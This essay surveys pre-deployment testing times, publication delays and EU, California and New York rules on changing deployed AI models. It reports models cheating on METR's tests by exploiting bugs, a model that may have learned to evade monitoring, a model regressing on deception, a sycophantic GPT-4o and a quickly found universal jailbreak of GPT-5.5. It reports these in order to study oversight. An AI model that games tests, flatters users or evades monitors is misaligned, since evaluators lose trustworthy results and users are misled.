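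OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with the first promise. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, names deception as one of the two areas where the model had got worse. OpenAI has done less well on announcements. Eight months after the promise, it took 25 days to report that it had cut GPT-5.2's thinking times. Subscribers would have noticed the difference just as they would with a model update, although OpenAI might argue that thinking time is only a setting.

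xAI promised in May 2025 to add checks on employees' changes to Grok's prompt, and it began publishing the prompts. The "MechaHitler" incident followed less than two months later. Stricter controls on unauthorized edits wouldn't necessarily have prevented it, because a company can approve a harmful prompt through its normal process.

In September 2025 Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous quality checks on the systems that serve users, and better tools for investigating complaints. Those checks may have helped in 2026, when Anthropic could immediately confirm that the API and the servers behind it were working properly. But they didn't catch the faults in Claude Code, which were outside those systems.

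Anthropic's 2026 promises are therefore mainly about the product. More of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public, and the company will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. It will try out changes that might make Claude less capable for longer and release them gradually. Anthropic also set up an account on X, with matching threads on GitHub, to explain its product decisions. It did not promise to publish Claude Code's system prompt or to announce every edit to it.

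## How long outside testing and publication take

Internal tests missed several of the faults described above, which is one reason for outsiders to test models too. The best-known outside testers are METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior; the UK AI Security Institute (AISI); and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They usually get a week or two with a model before its release, and sometimes only a few days.

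### Days of access and versions tested

METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before Anthropic released it on September 1, 2026. METR (2026) also had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks later. Other accounts are vaguer. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, about a joint US and UK government test in 2024, mentions only "a limited period of pre-deployment access".

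Testers often get a different version from the one the public later uses. METR's (2026) observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 concern an early checkpoint and date from September 23, 47 days before the release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, METR got an early checkpoint first and the final one three days later.

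*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen, collects the testing periods stated in testers' reports and in system cards, the documents that companies publish with new models. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual figures could be wrong. The table combines its entries for 2025 and 2026 with METR's later tests. SecureBio, which appears once, tests for biological risks. Dashes mark missing details.

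| Model | Released | Tester | Access or testing time | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR | About 1 week | – |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days | Early checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days | – |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | Early checkpoint |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | Apollo | Less than a week | – |
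| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Early, then final |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | Apollo | Less than 12 days | Two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
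| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 2026 | METR | – | Final, and "railfree" |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Sep 2026 | METR | 10 business days | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sep 2026 | METR | 10 business days | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Nov 2026 | METR | – | Early checkpoint |

For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI gave the access period as 15 days and METR as three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days. Testers may also spend only part of the access period testing. CAISI had access to Claude Opus 4.5 for a week, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior.

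Test results can depend on which checkpoint is tested. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, some checkpoints did better on tests related to weapons of mass destruction and others on tests of cyberattacks or autonomous work. To be cautious, Anthropic took every checkpoint's scores into account, which an outside tester with only one checkpoint can't do.

Versions also differ in their safety training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, outside testers may get a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both. A version without it is better for measuring what the model could do if its safeguards failed, but it can't show how the released model will respond to an ordinary user who asks about ibuprofen.

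### Whether testing time has shortened

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

The dates that miclchen collected are consistent with a large drop in outside testing time. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to test GPT-4, about seven months before its launch. Red-teamers worked on versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. In September 2024, METR had six days with o1-preview. These periods aren't fully comparable, because the GPT-4 figure counts from when OpenAI began recruiting experts, which may not be when they got access, and red-teaming is different work from METR's measurements of ability.

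Since then, the trend has depended on the tester. METR had about a week with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4.5, then two or three weeks with o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had about one week with Anthropic's models in early 2025 and two in September 2026. AISI had eight days with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 but only three working days with Opus 4.6. For many releases, companies disclose no testing period, so nobody can calculate an industry average from public information.

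Nearly all of these periods are short by the field's standards. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, recommends at least 20 business days for many assessments of substantially new systems, and the EU's code of practice uses the same figure. METR got its first checkpoint of GPT-5 20 business days before the release, and its work took three weeks. The two September 2026 tests had half the recommended time. A small update to a familiar model may need less time, but testers can't be sure an update is small until they have tested it.

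Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second on January 26, for a launch on February 5. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop.

A short test can still reveal a serious problem. In April 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a technique that let users get around OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. They may well have worked, but each fix creates a new version that needs its own test, and OpenAI released the model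 before AISI could properly test this one.

By September 2026, people were arguing about whether testers get access at all. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit the model to the UK's AISI before release but gave similar US organizations access. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute has "no teeth" if it relies on companies to volunteer their models.

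One refusal doesn't establish a policy, however. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* points out that AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra, and that Anthropic had given it Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's announcement of its next launch, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR and a group called Frontier Design as examples of outside testers, which leaves open whether AISI was another.

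### What takes the time

METR's dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how quickly a two-week evaluation can pass. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025, and sent OpenAI a list of questions the next day, including whether training might have encouraged the model to hide its reasoning. The most important answers took five days. OpenAI supplied another checkpoint on November 7 and confirmed on November 11 that this one was final.

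On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint's results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected its main results after that warning, sent OpenAI a first draft on November 14 and published on November 19. It therefore had at most a week to produce those results, and only two days before it sent the draft.

Companies and outside testers negotiate before testing begins, and companies rarely disclose how long the negotiations last. METR tested OpenAI's model under a nondisclosure agreement, and it tests Anthropic's under an unpaid agreement that covers AI research and development. Anthropic acknowledged giving outside testers "fairly short notice" for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

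Building new tests can take much longer than running old ones. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Most of these times come from contractors who have done the tasks, so a 20-hour task usually takes someone about 20 hours before METR can use it to measure a model. In late 2025 METR had very few tasks that long.

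The shortage became a problem as models improved. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, it ran 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before, and METR could not establish a limit. Doing so through tests alone would have required developing more hard tasks.

Long tasks also take a lot of computing. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens on each attempt, although going beyond 5 million helped only modestly. One attempt at each of the suite's 170 tasks could use up to 5.4 billion tokens.

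People then have to check the results, because models sometimes cheat by exploiting bugs in the test. In the same evaluation, a monitoring program flagged 27 of 385 attempts as possible cheating. METR's staff reviewed them and decided that 14 were cheating. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Repeating the same tasks for another week would probably not have helped much, because the model could have cheated again. METR would have needed tasks that were harder to exploit.

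Finally, the developer usually reviews the report. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's posts on both OpenAI models, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries. METR wrote that it had changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

This review can be quick. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, five days passed between the draft and publication. The loss of content may matter more to readers than the delay. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

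### From test to publication

METR now publishes its reports sooner after a model's launch than it used to. Going by the dates in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, its reports came out 86 days after launch for GPT-4o, 101 days for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 39 days for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Since April 2025, the reports it prepares with developers have generally appeared on launch day.

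Results published on launch day can still be old. METR's observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 were nearly seven weeks old when they appeared on November 9. For its current understanding, METR referred readers to its broader assessment of Anthropic, which it had published four days earlier and based on much more internal information.

Academic studies can take much longer, especially when people do the testing by hand. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in October 2025 and posted their paper about six months later, in April 2026. Much of the work was manual, and two people graded each of the 1,120 replies.

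By April 2026, ChatGPT users were getting other models. The main choices were GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, and GPT-5.5 arrived later that month. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o on February 13, and GPT-5 was due for removal the same month under the company's usual 90-day rule. A psychiatrist could not have learned from the paper how ChatGPT would respond to a delusional patient in April, but the paper's warning that the app and the API can behave differently was still useful.

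Another study of chatbots and delusions, by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London, had a similar problem. When Transformer described it in April 2026, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models it covered were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that week, and Anthropic had already released two newer versions of Opus.

Automated studies can appear sooner. Vasilyev finished a month of twice-daily chatbot tests on October 12, 2026, and the paper was out within eight weeks. Journal publication adds to the delay. Chen and colleagues posted their comparison of GPT-4's March and June 2023 versions that summer, but the journal version is dated April 2024. These individual cases don't establish a typical delay for any field. A medical study that needs patients to take part or doctors to grade answers would probably take at least as long as the one by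 Kirgis and colleagues.

OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model about once a month in 2026. A test of 10 business days fits between releases, but slower work does not. While METR conducted its broader assessment between August and October, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. At a monthly rate, a single company releases about six models during a six-month delay.

### Faster arrangements and their costs

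Outside testers can save time by doing a thorough assessment occasionally and a brief check at each release. METR carried out broad risk assessments in February and March 2026 and again from August to October. For its brief check of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on its earlier work and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It ran only a few tests of its own.

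However, much of the evidence comes from the company being assessed. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR assumed that OpenAI's statements about training were true and did not verify them independently. The earlier work also becomes less relevant as the models change.

Standing access to a company's internal systems could reduce this dependence, and testers would not have to wait for each release. It would also let them study questions that a short test can't settle. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR argued that a model that misbehaves less in tests might just have learned to evade monitoring, and that ruling this out requires deep access to internal systems. But testers with deeper access see more confidential material, so companies have more reason to redact what the testers publish, as Anthropic did in November.

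Automated tests can start as soon as a model is available, but their first scores may be wrong. A month after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 83.97% to 83.73% because a better detector found more cheating. Such corrections can also be large, as the range of results for GPT-5.6 Sol shows.

Automated suites also usually test the API, so they can miss what happens in the app. For example, Kirgis and colleagues point out that researchers cannot use a program to test at scale how ChatGPT routes sensitive messages.

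Researchers can also keep a benchmark current by adding models after it is published. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users, claiming to have human experiences or offering themselves as a replacement for human company. The benchmark has 969 opening messages, taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations, and 3,147 checks for particular violations.

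The team published these messages in May 2026, with results for 22 models. They later added four models released in September: Grok 4.7, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With these additions, the lowest violation rate fell from 27.2% (GPT-5.5) to 13.8% (Grok 4.7). Someone who had read only the May results would have had an outdated idea of how well the best chatbots behave.

Adding a model is fairly easy because each model gives one reply per message and Claude Opus 4.6 grades the replies. An automated judge can be biased, but the ranking hardly changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro graded them instead.

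Another risk is that developers may train later models on the published messages, deliberately or not, so the team kept 229 longer conversations private. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra had the lowest violation rates on these too, so their improvement wasn't limited to the public messages.

Keeping the same questions makes old and new models comparable, but it can hide new problems. For each message, the benchmark checks only for violations that the message provoked in at least one of three older models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4). If a new model responds badly in a way that none of those three did, that doesn't count as a violation. To find such failures, Huang and colleagues would have to label the messages again using newer models, which would take more time and make the scores harder to compare with earlier ones.

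## What laws and company policies require when a deployed model changes

Outside testers mostly decide for themselves when to retest a model. Laws and company policies can require a developer to retest a deployed model when it changes the model, or at least to notify someone. Such duties already apply in the European Union and California, and New York's start on January 1, 2027. Almost all of them depend on whether a change could make a catastrophe more likely, and the developer usually judges this itself.

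### Model reports in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

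The details are in a code of practice, and the European Commission (2025) published the code's safety chapter in July 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

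Under the code, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. Possible grounds include further training, access to new tools, more computing power per answer, a serious incident, and evidence that the earlier tests were inaccurate.

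A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the changed model. If it discovers a problem later, it has a "reasonable" amount of time to do this. The developer should send the AI Office the updated report, with a dated change log, within five business days of completing it. The public may get only a summary, or nothing.

For its most capable models, a developer must also update the report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model hasn't changed, or if it will release a more capable one within a month. At 2026's pace of releases, the second exception could apply often, though the new model would need its own report.

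Keeping a model's old name doesn't exempt an update from these rules, but an update doesn't automatically count as a new model either. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. How the rules apply to an update therefore depends on whether the change was material to the risks.

### California and New York

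California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It addresses catastrophic risks, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarizes as single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion.

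A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report is due by the time of release, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes. It covers basics such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators were involved.

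*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, so each developer sets its own threshold. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that ignores its own framework, but one that set a very high threshold and kept to it would seem to be complying.

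New York's RAISE Act may eventually offer a firmer definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026, that brought it closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the broad power the act gives the state's Department of Financial Services to write rules. The department could use that power to define which modifications count, without waiting for the legislature.

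### Deadlines for reporting incidents

A harmful change can also create a duty after the fact, if it leads to a serious enough incident.

| Rule | Incident | Initial report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU code | A death | 10 days | AI Office |
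| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services |

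Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call the 72-hour reporting deadline a marked departure from California's 15 days. The difference may be smaller in practice because the two periods start at different points. New York's begins when the developer has determined that a critical safety incident occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), while California's begins when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic needed weeks to work out what was wrong with Claude in August 2025, and a developer that took three weeks to determine that an incident had occurred would still have another three days to report it in New York.

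A New York incident report can also be brief. According to IRMI, which publishes information on insurance and risk, it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It doesn't have to list what the developer had recently changed.

None of the ten faults in the previous table clearly meets any of these definitions. The flattering version of GPT-4o comes closest, since the EU code counts serious harm to mental health, but that update came out before the code existed. Wrong characters, lost reasoning and shorter thinking times are well below the threshold. If a prompt edit made a chatbot less careful about ibuprofen, the developer would have to report it under these rules only if somebody was seriously harmed and the developer learned that its model was involved.

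### Company safety frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that describes when they will test a model for catastrophic risks. All three once used a numerical trigger for new tests but later replaced it with a judgment. The trigger was usually based on effective compute, which combines the amount of training computation with the efficiency of the training methods.

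| Company | Earlier trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Effective compute more than doubles (December 2023) | An update could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't cover (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | Effective compute grows fourfold, or six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements accumulate (May 2025) | A release is "significantly more capable" (July 2026) |
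| Google DeepMind | Effective compute grows sixfold, or three months of fine-tuning progress (May 2024) | A later version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance (September 2025) |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains the earlier, numerical trigger, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the later one, which uses the word "significantly" instead. The numerical trigger had an obvious weakness because a new prompt or a better harness uses no training compute. But outsiders could at least argue about whether a model had crossed the fourfold threshold, which is much harder to do with a word like "significantly".

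Anthropic compares a new release with every model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. A system card counts as such an analysis, and Anthropic publishes one with most major releases, so the baseline rises each time. Suppose a lab treats a 6-point gain on a capability index as significant, and each release gains 2 points. If each system card resets the comparison, three releases add 6 points without any of them triggering a separate analysis.

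As a safeguard, Anthropic promises a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, whether or not any single release was a big step. The report can describe the models as they were up to 30 days before publication, and outside review takes longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered models as of July 15 but appeared on November 5, after Anthropic had released at least four newer models. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models it reviewed were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

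Prompts, settings and harnesses get little attention in these policies. Changing them doesn't by itself trigger any requirement under Anthropic's policy, but if the company describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to the description or report noteworthy changes, generally in the next Risk Report. An ongoing change to a misuse filter could therefore go unreported for up to six months. OpenAI's 2025 framework goes further by covering significant changes to how an existing model is deployed, such as letting customers fine-tune it or adding major features. OpenAI has since tightened its safety requirements, so the current wording may differ.

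Company policies also change. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February 24 and July 8, 2026, about once every 34 days, which is roughly how often it releases a model. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the safety goals in the accompanying roadmap are explicitly not hard commitments.

### Three changes put to the test

The table applies these rules to three changes described earlier: the length limit in Claude Code's system prompt, Claude Code's lower default reasoning effort, and OpenAI's switch of the chat-latest alias to a retuned GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. None of these cases has produced a public ruling, so the table gives the most likely reading of each rule.

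| Rule | New prompt line | Lower default effort | New checkpoint under an alias |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | No duty | No duty | New report and assessment if the change was material to the risks |
| SB 53 | No duty | No duty | New report if OpenAI's own criteria count it as substantial |
| RAISE Act, had it applied | No duty | No duty | Probably the same as in California |
| The developer's own framework | No duty | No duty | New tests if it could plausibly reach a danger threshold |

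The new prompt line made Claude Code slightly worse at coding, which doesn't undermine the argument that the model's risks are acceptable. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on the same day, and California required a transparency report for the new model but not for the prompt change.

The EU code mentions more computing power per answer as a possible reason to update a report, whereas lowering the default effort reduces that power. Even raising the default might not be a reason to update. If a developer has already tested a model at its highest effort setting, moving ordinary users closer to that setting reveals no new capability.

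The new checkpoint is the only plausible candidate, because the code lists further training as an example. OpenAI described the August update as a change to focus, formatting and accuracy, none of which sounds like a new danger. Outsiders wouldn't necessarily know if OpenAI had notified the AI Office.

The EU code requires a developer to update its report only once it has grounds to think something has changed, so the code can miss changes the developer hasn't noticed. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users was a retrained checkpoint with a materially different tendency, and the code covers manipulation as well as weapons and cyberattacks. But OpenAI recognized the problem only after launch, so it would probably have seen no reason to hold the update back under the code either.

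### How medical device makers get changes approved in advance

Medical device regulators have dealt with a similar problem for longer. In the United States, a company normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software that improves with retraining. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The company can then make the planned changes without another review.

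Under FDA guidance on AI devices, first finalized in December 2024, a plan should list the specific changes the maker intends to make. For each change, it should describe how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and roll it out, including the scores needed to pass the tests and what the maker will tell users. The plan should also assess the risks of each change and of the changes in combination.

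For example, a hypothetical program finds 90% of collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and correctly clears 88% of healthy ones. Its maker wants to retrain it as hospitals buy new brands of scanner. The plan might require every new version to match both figures, overall and for each brand, on a set of scans that the maker never uses for training. A version that passes can go straight to hospitals; otherwise, the old version stays in use. Teaching the program to find pneumonia would fall outside the plan and need a new review, because it gives the program a new purpose.

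Some high-risk AI systems continue to learn after they go on sale. Under the EU's AI Act, a change to such a system doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider planned it and documented it in the original assessment. This rule applies to particular high-risk uses, such as hiring, and doesn't extend to general-purpose models.

A chatbot developer could copy parts of such a plan. OpenAI, for example, could define a class of routine edits to tone and thinking time, set tests and pass marks for those edits, and promise a full assessment of any other change. Anthropic has already taken a step in this direction by promising to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, though no regulator has agreed to the tests or checks the results.

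The hardest part to copy for a chatbot is the X-ray program's narrow purpose. The program does one job, and doctors can establish the right answers. People ask a chatbot about medicine, law, code and marriage, so no list of tests covers everything an edit might affect. The length limit in Claude Code passed Anthropic's original tests, so it would also have passed under a plan based on those tests.

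Incentives also differ. A device maker accepts a detailed plan because it would otherwise need another FDA review, which takes time and money. Chatbot developers don't need approval for most updates, so a regulator has little to offer them in return for a plan unless it first creates a review that the plan would let them avoid.

### Amodei's November plan

Some proposals would create such a review, at least for the most powerful models. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for federal legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a general pause but argues that AI development needs to slow down enough to be safe. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, goes through the plan's five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

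- Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- Developers would wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
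- Models that crossed certain capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching progress in safety and security.

Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model speeds up the development of its successor. Anthropic has begun with a shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though its safety and security teams can use it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the delay over time.

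A wait of 60 to 90 days includes roughly 43 to 64 working days. METR had 10 working days with each of the two Anthropic models it tested in September, so a wait that long could give outsiders far more time if they get access when it starts. The wait wouldn't necessarily delay the model's release to customers.

The plan does little about changes to models already in use. As Parekh describes them, its triggers are training, internal use, release and jumps in capability, so a prompt edit or a new default setting would go unnoticed under them. An evaluator inside the company with an employee's access might still see such a change when it happens, but current laws give outsiders no comparable access.

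### Too much regulation, or too little

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, called it "regulatory capture", accusing a leading company of helping to write rules that it can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. Sacks had made a similar complaint in October about a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic. The bill set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^25 operations, and Sacks warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

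Sacks has a point about fixed thresholds. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold that once covered only a few of the largest companies will cover more each year. People who want regulation share some of his suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that OpenAI's legislative proposal spelled out the preemption of other laws in far more detail than the thresholds, measurement methods and testing bodies the system would depend on.

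The charge fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Mandatory testing and on-site evaluators would be easier for a company that already has large safety teams. The waiting period mostly restrains the leading company, since a company catching up has no significantly more capable model to hold back. Preemption also seems to have become less of a problem. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the leaked October draft not clearly better than passing nothing because it would have overridden so much state law, but in November Amodei asked for a federal floor that states could exceed.

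Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day pledge almost absurdly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of Claude to get from the start of runaway self-improvement to an extremely dangerous system. The pledge would add 84 days over those six generations, while the proposed law would add between 360 and 540. The longer delay is a real one, but it depends on developers and regulators agreeing on which models count as "significantly more capable".

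Sacks prefers product liability to regulatory approval. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe will try this when its strict liability rules start on December 9, 2026. The new EU directive treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect it introduces in a later update. The directive covers changes to prompts and settings, which the safety laws mostly miss. But it applies only after someone has been harmed, and the victim may struggle to show which version they were using.

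### Would notice of every change slow safety fixes?

The usual objection to a broader duty is that it would delay urgent repairs. When OpenAI saw that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night. If it had needed to complete a risk assessment first, millions of people would have used the faulty version for longer. A detailed public notice about a misuse filter could also help attackers find its weaknesses.

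This is a strong argument against requiring approval for every change, but a weaker one against requiring notice, since a company can make the change first and report it afterwards. Some medical device rules already work this way. A maker that corrects a device to reduce a health risk must generally tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting the correction. For some high-risk devices, a maker can strengthen a warning before the FDA approves the new text, once the agency has confirmed receiving the application. If a 10-day rule had applied to ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had to disclose its January 2026 cuts to thinking time by late January, rather than on February 4, when it did. Sensitive details could go to the regulator alone, as Model Reports do in the EU.

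The volume of notices is a more serious difficulty. OpenAI announced about eleven changes to existing ChatGPT models in a year, and filing a short notice every 33 days would hardly slow it down. But coding agents change much more often, and developers constantly test variants on small groups of users. A rule that covered all of these changes would produce more notices than anyone could read. A workable rule would need a cutoff, such as covering only changes to the default that most users get, and a standard format that lets testers search the notices by date and layer.

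## How quickly an outside audit goes out of date: a calculation

An outside audit describes the version the testers used, so it goes out of date when the provider changes that version. Rough figures exist for how often providers make changes, how often auditors retest and how long results take to appear. Together they give an estimate of how much of the time a published audit still describes what customers are getting.

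Suppose that a provider changes a product λ times a year on average, at random moments, and that any change puts the last audit out of date. The chance that the provider still serves the audited version after t years is

e^(−λt)

At 2.4 changes a year, that chance is 82% after one month, 55% after three months and 9% after a year. If auditors return every T years, the average of this chance between one audit and the next is

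coverage = (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

Coverage is the share of the time when the latest audit describes the current version.

Search engines have the same problem, because their stored copies of web pages go out of date when the originals change. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, derived both formulas for crawlers, the programs that revisit pages to update the copies. If a crawler visits a page as often as the page changes, the copy is current only 63% of the time. Some visits find nothing new, others come after several changes, and every change goes unnoticed until the next visit. To keep copies current 80% of the time, the crawler has to visit about twice as often as the pages change.

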